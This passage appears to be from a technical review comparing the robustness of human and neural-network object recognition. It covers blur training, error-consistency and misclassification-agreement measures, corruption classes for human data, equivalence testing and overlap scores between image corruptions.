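Blur is a useful test case because people see it constantly, while the photographs used to train networks are mostly sharp. The edges of the visual field have low resolution, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are slightly blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) asked whether networks' limited exposure to blur explains some of the differences between networks and human vision.

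They trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. The standard versions were trained only on clear images. For the "weak-blur" versions, 69.4% of the images were clear and most of the rest were slightly blurred. This mix was based on measurements of how often objects are out of focus during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. The "strong-blur" versions were trained on clear images and four levels of Gaussian blur in equal proportions, so four-fifths of their images were blurred.

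Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. Training on strong blur helped with defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, all the pixel noises, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation. It did not help with snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, saturation or spatter. This is probably because networks trained on strong blur came to rely more on coarse structure. Noise and compression damage coarse structure less than fine detail, while fog and low contrast weaken both.

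These gains seem to contradict the 2018 experiment, in which a network trained on blur was still close to chance on uniform noise. Severity may explain much of the difference, because Jang and Tong tested five strengths of each corruption, including mild ones, whereas the 2018 study used one harsh level. Jang and Tong also trained on a mix of clear and blurred images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

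The blur-trained networks also behaved more like people. On the 17 image sets from the 2021 Tübingen study, they were more accurate and their answers matched people's more often. On images with conflicting shape and texture, strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time, much more often than standard networks but less often than people.

Jang and Tong then compared the networks with brain activity. They used existing brain scans of ten people to calculate how similarly each visual area responded to different objects. They did the same calculation for each layer of a network and correlated the two patterns of similarity. Blur-trained networks matched human responses better in early and later visual areas. They also better predicted the activity of individual monkey neurons in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, but not in the later areas V4 and IT.

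A closer match to the brain does not always mean better recognition. When images contained only fine detail, different objects produced responses in people's early visual areas that were hard to tell apart, but standard networks distinguished the objects very well. The blur-trained networks matched the brain better partly because they confused the objects more.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained versions of AlexNet on the 16 categories and collected 6,817 answers from 170 people online. A network trained on an equal mix of blurred and sharp images became about as robust to blur as people, even at strengths it had not trained on. It still did worse than people on images reduced to a narrow band of detail, particularly fine detail. Training with blur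 did not improve its performance on images with alternate squares greyed out, which people handle well, and only slightly increased its preference for shape over texture. Their blur was milder than the strongest blur in the later study, which may explain the smaller effect on shape preference.

Another of their experiments tested whether a network learns to handle blur in general or separately for each category. When the training included blurred images of every category but one, the network recognised blurred images of that category 19% of the time, compared with 78% for the others. When half of the categories had no blurred training images, accuracy on blurred images of those categories fell to 5%, about chance. These results may underestimate what the network learned about blur, because it could have learned to rule out the categories it had never seen blurred whenever it detected blur.

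The severity of the corruption in the training images also matters. In the conference abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared AlexNet and VGG-19 with people who watched images gradually emerge from extreme blur or noise. Blur training improved robustness to both corruptions, while training on snow, fog and rain helped much less. They attribute the difference to severity, because networks trained on milder noise also gained much less. Noise-trained networks had the highest correlation with human recognition thresholds, so noise training, like blur training, makes networks more like people.

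### Implications for the blur gap

For networks trained only on ImageNet, too little exposure to blurred images probably explains most of the blur gap. Brief retraining on blurred images removed about half of the gap for ResNet-50, and longer training on a mix of sharp and blurred images brought AlexNet, a much older network, close to human robustness. Training on one type of blur also helped with others, so developers don't need examples of every type. Jang and Tong recommend adding blurred images to the training of most vision systems.

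The gap that Shen and colleagues found for the best models is harder to explain, because web images used for training already include some blur. That blur may have been too rare and too weak to close the gap. People tend to discard badly blurred photographs, and in the experiments above, training on weak corruptions gave much smaller gains than training on strong ones. None of these studies tested this explanation by training a leading model on strong blur and comparing it with people at every severity.

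Such training would also make a blur test a poor guide to how the model performs on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend holding out a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as researchers already do with images.

### What networks can't show about human learning

Jang and Tong propose that experience of blur has a primary role in making human vision robust. Their results show that blur can have this effect in a network, but not that people acquire their robustness in the same way, because the experiments changed only the images used to train the networks.

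Babies see poorly at first, and their vision sharpens over their first few years. Yoshihara and colleagues imitated this by training a network on increasingly sharp images, but it ended up hardly more robust to blur than one trained only on sharp images. To become robust, it needed blurred examples throughout training. More detailed imitations of infancy have worked better. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) simulates the development of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision together, and reports greater robustness to corruptions and a strong reliance on shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater robustness, using unlabelled videos. The failure of one simple training schedule is therefore weak evidence about whether early blur helps children.

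Studying children gives more direct evidence. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) investigated whether people's robustness comes only from long experience with distorted images. If it did, young children should be much less robust than adults. They instead describe children as "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of blur, since children of any age have already seen a lot of it.

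## Whether people and models fail on the same images

Accuracy shows how many images an observer gets right but not which ones. Suppose a person and a network each recognise eight of ten blurred photographs. If both miss the same two, those photographs are probably hard to recognise by any method. If the person misses two cats while the network misses a chair and a boat, they probably rely on different information, even though both score 80%.

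The difference matters when people and networks work together, because one can correct the other's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. It also matters when choosing which corruptions to test, since two corruptions may lower accuracy equally but cause different mistakes.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on an image with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

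$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the agreement that the experimenter observes. A score of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A negative score means that one tends to succeed where the other fails.

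For example, two observers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 would by chance both be right on 72% of images and both be wrong on 2%, for an expected agreement of 0.74. If they actually agree on 80% of images, most of that agreement comes from both being accurate, and their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

The highest score these two observers could get is 0.62, because on at least 10% of the images one is right and the other is wrong, so they can agree on at most 90%. A larger difference in accuracy lowers this limit, and if one observer makes no mistakes, the score is 0 whatever the other does. A low score is therefore good evidence of different strategies only when accuracies are similar. A high score doesn't prove that the strategies are the same, because different strategies can lead to the same mistakes.

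*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the error consistency score using a model in which one observer copies some of the other's answers and works independently on the rest. If both are equally accurate, the score equals the share of copied answers, so a score of 0.3 corresponds to copying 30% of the answers.

### Misclassification agreement

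Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers were. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) give the example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. They compare the problem to a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding.

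Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers get wrong:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{q_{\text{obs}} - q_{\text{exp}}}{1 - q_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\qquad q_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{i} a_i b_i$$

where *q*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of these images on which both give the same wrong answer, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the shares of each observer's answers that go to category *i*. Suppose two observers both fail on 50 images and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them, while chance predicts 5. Their misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

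Correcting for chance matters because networks tend to choose from only a few categories when an image is badly degraded. If two networks each answer "bottle" for 90% of the images that both get wrong, they will agree on at least 81% of them by chance.

Error consistency and misclassification agreement can give different results. In the 2021 Tübingen data, Xu and colleagues found high error consistency with low misclassification agreement mostly under severe corruption, where two observers often failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. The opposite pattern occurred mostly at high accuracy, where few shared mistakes remained to compare.

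### Networks agree with each other more than with people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks on edge drawings, silhouettes, ordinary photographs and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On the combined images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet's consistency with people was slightly higher, at 0.080, although it is a much less accurate network.

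Networks agreed with each other far more than with people, even when their designs differed. CORnet-S has feedback connections and is modeled on the brain's visual areas, but its error consistency was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people. Combining several such networks would therefore correct fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. Their evidence was that two different networks trained on ImageNet agreed more than two copies of one network trained on different image sets.

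The 2021 experiments also tested whether more robust models make more human-like mistakes. More accurate models had clearly higher error consistency with people on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and low-pass filtered (blurred) images. This was not the case for the other 12 image sets, which include noise, low contrast and rotation.

Part of this pattern may be a side effect of the measure. People were more accurate than the models on the first five sets, so a more accurate model was also closer to human accuracy, which raises its highest possible score. On the other 12, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further gains moved them away from human accuracy. But accuracy and training set size don't fully explain how closely a model's errors match people's. CLIP's errors were the closest match, while Noisy Student, trained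 on a similar number of images, was more accurate but had low error consistency with people.

### How precise the scores are

Most studies report error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the existing trials, allowing the same trial to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the score for each sample. The middle 95% of these scores forms a confidence interval.

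In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in 2021. The intervals were widest when observers were almost always right or almost always wrong. With few trials, scores in these cases also tended to be too low.

Averaging over many conditions makes these comparisons more reliable. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data, people clearly agreed more with each other than with models. The ranking of the 52 models was less certain, because each model's uncertainty interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. Rankings from resampled data had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original ranking, which means about 94% of model pairs kept their order on average. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and human behaviour, a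 CLIP model came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Most conditions in the Tübingen data have only 160 to 640 images. The general gap between people and models is still well supported, but small differences between models, including those on a single corruption, are not.

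### Error consistency on LAION-C

Li and colleagues also measured error consistency between people and models on LAION-C. They report values from 0 to 0.4, although the caption of their plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. The range is similar to the one for older models in 2021, so they conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They also suggest that higher accuracy now indicates a less human-like model.

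The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each participant saw different images, so Li and colleagues had only one human answer per image and could not measure how well people agree with each other. If two people's agreement on these images were only 0.4, a model that scored 0.4 for agreement with people would be as human-like as another person.

The accuracy limit also matters for individual corruptions. On the luminance checkerboard, the best vision model (98.6% correct) and the average person (53.1%) could reach an error consistency of at most about 0.03 across all images. A low score on this corruption would show only that the model is much more accurate.

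Mixing severities has the opposite effect. Suppose two observers are each 90% correct on mild images and 10% correct on severe ones, and their mistakes at each level are unrelated. On a set with equal numbers of mild and severe images, each is 50% correct overall, so they would be expected to agree on 50% of images by chance. They actually agree on 82%, which gives an error consistency of 0.64, only because both find severe images harder. The 2021 study avoided this problem by calculating a score for each severity and then averaging. Li and colleagues compared each model with a single list of human answers. If they calculated one score over the whole list, their values are too high to compare with those from 2021, and overstate the agreement at any given severity.

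### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* addresses the problem of severity by sorting its 65 conditions into four difficulty groups based on human accuracy and comparing errors within each group. Each condition is one corruption at one severity, or a single change such as turning photographs into sketches.

The study set the boundaries between groups by fitting mixtures of bell-shaped curves to the scores, and two standard statistical criteria favoured four curves. The far group was less compact than the others, perhaps because few conditions fell into that range.

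| Difficulty group | Human accuracy | Agreement between people | Model families, most human-like first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Near normal | Too few errors for a reliable comparison | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately reduced | High, often including the same wrong answer | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, then vision transformers |
| Far | Greatly reduced but above chance | Lower, especially on the wrong answer | Vision-language models and vision transformers, then convolutional networks |
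| Extreme | At chance | Little or none | Left out |

In the near group, people tended to fail on the same images and often made the same mistake. A moderate corruption seems to make certain images misleading, for example by making a cat look like a dog to most people. In the far group, mistakes depended more on the individual. Low contrast was a partial exception. People still agreed closely on which faint images they could recognise, but they rarely gave the same wrong answers for the others.

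The study ranked the 31 models by averaging each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then dividing by the same average for pairs of people. For example, if the average is 0.5 between people and 0.2 between a model and people, the model's ratio is 0.4. The ranking uses one representative condition of each corruption in each group.

Vision-language models were among the most human-like in both groups. Convolutional networks were about as human-like in the near group but less so in the far group, where vision transformers caught up with the vision-language models. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion match the table.

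The proposed explanation is that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. Under moderate corruption, texture and shape still indicate the same answer, so networks that rely on texture make much the same mistakes as people. Severe corruption destroys the texture, but transformers, which rely on it less, can still use the coarse shape.

Differences in accuracy could also explain this change in order. If people are 80% correct and a transformer is 95% correct, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.35. If people are 50% correct and a convolutional network is only 10% correct, the limit is 0.20. Error consistency between two people with similar accuracy is not limited in this way, so dividing by the human score does not correct for the problem. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on mild corruptions, and convolutional networks often failed on severe ones, which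 would shift the rankings in the direction the study found.

The families also differ in training data. The vision-language models are versions of CLIP and BLIP trained on large collections of captioned images, while nearly all the others were trained on ImageNet. The families overlap in architecture, since some CLIP models process images with a convolutional network and the "transformer" group includes EfficientNet, which is convolutional. The change in order is therefore better evidence that results depend on difficulty than that any one architecture sees as people do.

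In both groups, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other on the combined measure. Some models approached the human level in the near group on misclassification agreement alone, but people still shared more of their failures with each other than with almost any model.

People often recognised more images than the models did under strong low-pass filtering, which blurs images. People also agreed with each other on the wrong answers much more than models agreed with people, and this gap was wider than under high-pass filtering or low contrast. Convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell close to zero, while vision-language models' error consistency with people stayed unusually high. This fits the 2021 finding that models that handle blur better also make more human-like errors on blurred images.

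A model with relatively high error consistency can still make mistakes in a different pattern from people. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* examines lopsided confusions, such as calling cats dogs more often than dogs cats. In the 2018 data, people showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%, but the average imbalance was 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. Networks' imbalances were therefore larger and concentrated in fewer pairs. This was also true of the models with the most human-like error consistency, including CLIP. Training on corrupted images made the imbalances as small as people's or smaller, but did not spread them over as many pairs.

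### Whether difficulty or corruption type shapes human errors

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also examines whether people's mistakes depend more on the type of corruption or on its difficulty. Error consistency can't be used for this because it requires both sets of answers to be for the same images. The study instead uses class-level error divergence, which Xu and colleagues introduced in a slightly different form alongside misclassification agreement.

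For each true category, this measure compares two distributions of wrong answers, such as the shares of misidentified cats that people called dogs, bears or something else. The difference ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they have no answers in common. The measure then averages the differences over all categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

The study compared people's errors between every pair of conditions, grouping the pairs by whether they shared a difficulty group and by whether they shared a corruption type. Errors were more similar for pairs in the same difficulty group than for pairs in different groups, with an effect size of −0.599. For pairs with the same corruption type, the effect size was only −0.161. These effect sizes are differences between averages, measured in standard deviations, and are negative because more similar errors have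 a lower divergence. The similarity of people's errors was therefore more closely related to difficulty than to corruption type.

This could make some corruptions redundant for human measurement. If two equally difficult corruptions lead people to make the same mistakes, a tester who has a detailed record of errors for one might not need a similar record for the other. The tester would still have to measure human accuracy on both to know that they are equally difficult. Models would also still need to be tested on both. When Klein and colleagues ranked the 52 models separately for each of the 17 image sets, all pairs of rankings were correlated, but only some of them strongly.

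The finding's main weakness is that people make few mistakes on easy images. At 95% accuracy, one person makes eight errors in 160 images, or one for every two categories. Four people together make about two per category. To avoid basing a distribution on so few answers, the method adds half an imaginary answer to each of the 16 possible responses. This adds eight imaginary answers per category, four times the number of real ones.

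This makes easy conditions look alike. Suppose people mistake two cats for dogs under one mild corruption and two cats for bears under another. The wrong answers don't overlap, so the divergence should be 1, but including the imaginary answers lowers it to about 0.1. The study acknowledges that sparse errors may explain some of the similarity in the near group, where conditions clustered most tightly.

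The comparison can also understate the effect of corruption type. Each type includes conditions from nearly normal to unrecognisable, so errors within a type would vary widely even if type mattered a great deal. A fairer test would match conditions on difficulty and number of errors, then check whether those of the same type are more alike. The study does not report such a test, but it reports that some conditions of the same type clustered together in the far group, where people made many more mistakes. Corruption type may therefore matter most where there are enough errors to detect its effect.

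The Tübingen data also include only one type of noise that changes pixels independently and only one ordinary blur. They can show that equally difficult noise and blur may produce similar mistakes, but not whether Gaussian noise could replace shot noise in testing, or whether one kind of blur could replace another.

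## Which corruptions are interchangeable for people

The crowdsourced data from Shen and colleagues suit this question better because they cover four kinds of noise and six kinds of blur. Shen and colleagues wanted to know which corruptions could share one set of human data. They reasoned that software can often produce the same visual effect in several ways. Most people would struggle to tell Gaussian noise from impulse noise, for example, and corruptions that look the same should make objects equally hard to recognise.

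### The noise class and the blur class

Shen and colleagues plotted human accuracy against visual change for each of the 14 corruptions, using the same smoothed curves as for VCR. They drew an 83% confidence interval around each curve and treated corruptions as similar if their intervals overlapped. This gave two classes of similar corruptions, and five corruptions fit neither.

| Class | Corruptions | Human data sets required |
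|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise | 1 |
| Blur | Blur, median blur, Gaussian blur, glass blur and defocus blur | 1 |
| No class | Motion blur, brightness, frost, hue and saturation, colour jitter | 5 |

Human curves for prediction consistency showed the same similarities. A tester who collected one human data set per class would need seven instead of 14, or about 35,000 answers on corrupted images instead of 70,000. Only later studies can collect less data this way, since Shen and colleagues had to measure all 14 corruptions to find the classes.

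The paper does not explain why motion blur falls outside the blur class. Motion blur may differ because it smears a picture in a single direction, so edges running in that direction stay sharp. The other five blurs remove detail in every direction.

A corruption can be closer in average accuracy to one outside its class than to one within it. The study's model scores imply human accuracy areas of about 0.837 for median blur, 0.820 for glass blur and 0.814 for frost. Glass blur is closer to frost, which is outside its class, than to median blur, which is in the same class. The curves for frost and glass blur presumably differ in shape, with one starting to fall earlier but less steeply.

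The choice of human curve hardly matters for a weak model. ResNet-50 has an HMRI of 0.569 under glass blur, and the score would be about 0.56 using the human curve for median blur or about 0.57 using the one for frost. Both errors are much smaller than the gain from brief retraining, which raised the score to 0.770. The choice matters more for a model near human level, where a small error could determine whether its HMRI reaches 1.

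### Why the intervals are 83%

Researchers usually report 95% confidence intervals, but requiring that two intervals not overlap is a much stricter test for a difference than it seems. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, *s*, their difference has a standard error of √2 × *s* and is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.77*s*. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are more than 2 × 1.96 × *s*, or 3.92*s*, apart, which happens about 0.6% of the time if the true values are equal.

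Narrower intervals solve the problem. If each interval extends *z* standard errors either side of its estimate, the two stop overlapping at a distance of 2*zs*. Setting this equal to the threshold for significance gives

$$2z = 1.96\sqrt{2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad z \approx 1.386$$

An interval of ±1.386 standard errors has a confidence level of 83.4%. Said (2014) calculates the same figure in *independent t tests and the 83 confidence interval*. Simulations give similar results even when the intervals are lopsided. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, repeatedly drew pairs of samples from the same skewed population. In a typical case, the 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, close to the 95% that a 5% test should give.

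The rule assumes that the two estimates are independent and about equally precise. *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong and Poirier, 2025) gives a formula for other cases. If one standard error is three times the other, the 83.4% intervals fail to overlap about 8% of the time when there is no true difference. If the standard errors are equal but the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, that rate falls to about 0.6%, and the rule misses many real differences.

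Human accuracy curves for different corruptions are probably not fully independent, because each starts from accuracy on clean images, which should be about the same for every corruption. This matters most for shot and impulse noise, which have few mildly corrupted test images. The mild ends of their curves could look alike even if people responded differently to the two noises.

The rule also compares two numbers, but each curve covers the whole range of visual change. Suppose two corruptions affect people identically and a tester compares them separately in 39 bins. If each bin has a 5% error rate and the results are independent, the tester would find a false difference in at least one bin 86% of the time. Smoothing links neighbouring bins and makes such errors less common, but the error rate for a whole curve is still not 5%. Shen and colleagues do not specify how much of two curves must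 overlap.

Corruptions form a class only if the intervals of every pair overlap. If three corruptions have intervals of 77–83%, 81–87% and 85–91%, the middle interval overlaps both of the others, but those two don't overlap each other, so the three aren't a class. Checking every pair takes six comparisons for the four noises and ten for the five blurs.

### Failing to find a difference does not prove similarity

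Even an exact 5% significance test would not show that two corruptions are interchangeable. Overlapping intervals mean only that the study did not detect a difference. The true difference could be zero, or it could be large enough to matter but too small for the study to detect.

Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, illustrates this with a study of mood in which two groups differ by 0.32 points on a rating scale. The difference is far from significant with 15 people per group (*p* = 0.42), but clearly significant with 200 people per group and the same averages (*p* = 0.003). A researcher who treats non-significance as similarity would call the groups alike in the small study and different in the large one.

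The same problem affects the corruption classes. With about 125 human answers per bin and accuracy near 50%, the 83% interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so two corruptions could differ by 12 points in one bin and still count as similar. Smoothing narrows the intervals, so the study could probably detect smaller differences. But with a quarter as many answers, the intervals would be twice as wide and more corruptions would appear interchangeable, which is a flaw in a criterion meant to save money on human data.

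### What an equivalence test would require

An equivalence test starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists, whereas a standard significance test starts by assuming that there is none. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and tests whether the data rule out a true difference at least that large. For two averages, the usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

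In Lakens's example, the margin is half a point in either direction. The study with 15 people per group is inconclusive, because its interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. With 200 per group, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.14, just inside the margin. The larger study therefore shows that the groups differ, but by too little to matter, which a test for overlap can't show.

For whole curves, the researcher also has to choose how to measure the distance between them. *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) uses the largest gap at any point. Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regression curves*, use the area between the curves. For two human accuracy curves *h*₁ and *h*₂, these distances are

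$$d_\infty = \max_v |h_1(v) - h_2(v)| \qquad\qquad d_1 = \int_0^1 |h_1(v) - h_2(v)|\,dv$$

where *v* is visual change. If two curves are identical except over a tenth of the range, where they are 20 points apart, the largest gap is 0.20 but the area is only 0.02. With a margin of 0.05, the curves are equivalent by area but not by largest gap.

The area between two human curves suits VCR because VCR is itself an average over the range. If the two curves have areas of about 0.82 and the area between them is 0.02, replacing one with the other can change a model's HMRI by at most about 0.025. A tester who can accept that error could set the margin at 0.02. The largest gap between the curves is the safer measure for claiming that a model matches people at every severity.

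To test the area, Bastian and colleagues fit two curves that are exactly the margin apart and simulate many data sets from them. They conclude that the real curves are equivalent only if the observed area is smaller than 95% of the simulated areas. The method assumes normally distributed errors, so it would need to be modified for Shen and colleagues' data, in which each human answer is either right or wrong and about five people judged each image.

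Such a test may need more data than the study collected. If people are 50% correct on two corruptions at a single severity, a researcher would need about 1,700 independent answers per corruption to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is under 5 percentage points, or about 430 for a margin of 10 points. The study collected 125 per bin. Testing the area would need fewer answers at each severity, because it combines evidence from the whole range.

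The noise and blur classes are therefore reasonable hypotheses with some support. Shen and colleagues have published the human data, so other researchers could run an equivalence test without recruiting new participants, although the result might be inconclusive.

### A quick screening test

Shen and colleagues also propose a quicker way to decide whether a new corruption needs its own human data. Participants look at corrupted images without knowing which corruptions were used, and judge whether the same function produced them. If they can't tell two corruptions apart, they should be right about as often as if they guessed. A binomial test checks whether they did better than guessing by calculating how likely their number of correct answers would be by chance.

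For example, suppose a participant makes 20 judgments and half of the trials show the same corruption. Someone guessing has a 50% chance of being right on each trial and gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that the participant can see a difference.

A score of 14 or lower is weak evidence that the participant can't tell the corruptions apart. Someone who is right 70% of the time on average would still score below 15 in 58% of such tests. With 100 judgments, the test would detect this ability about 98% of the time. Shen and colleagues report that each pair of corruptions gave statistically significant results in less than a minute. But a significant result means that people can tell the corruptions apart, and the test is meant to find similar pairs. Identifying those also requires an equivalence test, with a margin such as "right less than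 60% of the time".

The test's results also depend on who takes it. Shen and colleagues recommend participants with normal eyesight and a basic knowledge of image corruptions. This should reduce careless answers, but these participants might notice differences in texture that don't affect whether people can recognise a dog.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that two corruptions can look very different and still impair people equally. The test would classify them as dissimilar, and the tester would collect human data unnecessarily. This is a safer mistake than reusing data wrongly.

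### How much time screening saves

According to Shen and colleagues, screening reduces the time for an experiment from about 5.55 hours to 5 minutes, which is a 67-fold reduction. A full experiment uses 2,000 images and five participants per image, and the resulting 10,000 answers take 5.56 hours at about two seconds each. The 5 minutes presumably represent five participants who spend up to a minute each.

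However, the longer time is for one corruption, while the shorter one is for one pair. To classify a new corruption, a tester would have to compare it with one member of each class and with the five unclassed corruptions, which takes about 35 minutes for the seven comparisons. A match saves the tester about five hours, but if there is none, the tester still has to run the full experiment.

Screening a whole set saves proportionally less. Screening all 91 pairs of 14 corruptions would take 7.6 hours, and the seven remaining full experiments would take 38.9 hours. The total of about 46 hours is about 40% less than the 78 hours needed for full experiments on all 14. A tester could save more time by skipping some pairs once the classes began to emerge.

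These figures include only the time people spend answering. The 78 hours average about 36 seconds for each of the 7,718 participants, so recruitment, instructions and qualification tests may well have taken longer than the task. Reusing human data saves that time too.

Models are easier to test than people because researchers don't have to recruit participants and can reuse the same images for every later model. Shen and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours of computing to generate 50,000 images for one corruption, and then 30 to 60 minutes to test a model on them. Researchers therefore have less reason to leave out corruptions when testing models.

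### The classes do not carry over to models

Gaussian and uniform noise belong to the same class for people, but most models had higher HMRI and MRSI scores under uniform noise. Models' curves for the two noises did not differ significantly up to a visual change of 0.8, but under more severe corruption, models did better with uniform noise.

One possible reason is that uniform noise has a fixed maximum, whereas Gaussian noise occasionally changes a pixel by a very large amount. Shen and colleagues do not test this explanation. They note that the difference matters because a deployed system may encounter an unknown type of noise, and a network could be vulnerable to one type even if people cope equally well with all of them.

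The contrast between people and models may be partly due to sample size. Models classified 50,000 images per corruption, or about 1,300 per bin if the images are spread evenly, compared with about 125 human answers. At 50% accuracy, the smallest difference the 83% rule would detect is then about 4 points for a model and about 12 points for people. If both did 8 points better under uniform noise, the rule could detect the difference for models but miss it for people.

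In the 2018 experiments, training models on salt-and-pepper noise did not help them with uniform noise. This is stronger evidence that models can treat similar noises differently. Salt-and-pepper noise closely resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, which is in the same class as uniform noise for people. A tester who reuses one human curve for all four noises should therefore still test models on each of them.

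### Missing human data for weather

The classes help little with weather, because frost is the only effect in the study that puts anything between the camera and the object. Brightness, which ImageNet-C also counts as weather, changes only the light. About 5,000 of the 70,000 human answers concern frost, if the answers were spread evenly across the effects. None concern snow, fog or rain.

Other human data sets do not fill this gap. Dodge and Karam tested people on blur and noise, and Parde and colleagues compared networks with human recognition thresholds for blur and noise. The first Tübingen study, by Geirhos and colleagues, covered colour, contrast, uniform noise and eidolons. None of the 12 manipulations in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* is a weather effect.

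Low contrast may be the closest existing substitute for fog, since both reduce the difference between light and dark areas. But fog also brightens the picture and varies across it, and no study appears to have compared the human curves for the two. Frost is an even less certain substitute for snow, because frost matched none of the other 13 corruptions. Full experiments on snow, fog and rain would take about 17 hours of participants' answering time, at 5.55 hours each.

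## Training experiments that measure overlap between corruptions

Laugros and colleagues devised the overlap score to identify which corruptions are redundant for testing models, which human data can't show. They reasoned that if training a network on either of two corruptions also makes it robust to the other, the two corruptions probably damage similar features of an image.

### How the overlap score works

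The calculation starts with a network's robustness to a corruption *c*, which is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones:

$$R_c = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Finding the overlap between corruptions *c*₁ and *c*₂ then takes six steps:

1. Apply each corruption to a copy of the training images.
2. Train three identical networks: a standard one on clean images only, *m*₁ with images corrupted by *c*₁, and *m*₂ with images corrupted by *c*₂.
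3. Apply each corruption to a copy of the test images.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test images and on both corrupted copies.
5. Convert these accuracies into robustness scores.
6. Combine the robustness scores into the overlap score:

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

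The first fraction divides the gain in robustness to *c*₂ from training on *c*₁ by the gain from training on *c*₂ itself. The second fraction swaps *c*₁ and *c*₂. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, or 0 if that average is negative, and a corruption's overlap with itself is 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. All three networks are 80% correct on clean images.

| Network | Accuracy on noise (%) | Robustness to noise | Accuracy on blur (%) | Robustness to blur |
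|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Trained on noise | 72 | 0.90 | 56 | 0.70 |
| Trained on blur | 48 | 0.60 | 64 | 0.80 |

Training on noise raises robustness to blur by 0.20, compared with 0.30 for training on blur, a ratio of 0.67. Training on blur raises robustness to noise by 0.10, compared with 0.40 for training on noise, a ratio of 0.25. The overlap score is the average of the two ratios, 0.46.

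The average doesn't show that noise training helps much more with blur than blur training helps with noise. A score of 0 can also be misleading, because the two ratios cancel out if training on one corruption helps with a second but training on the second does equal harm to performance on the first.

The score is least reliable for corruptions that do little damage. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of clean images and 68.0% of images with ImageNet-C's brightness changes, so its robustness is already 0.89. If training on brightness added 0.04, a chance difference of 0.01 between two training runs would change the ratio by 0.25.

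### Overlaps within ImageNet-C

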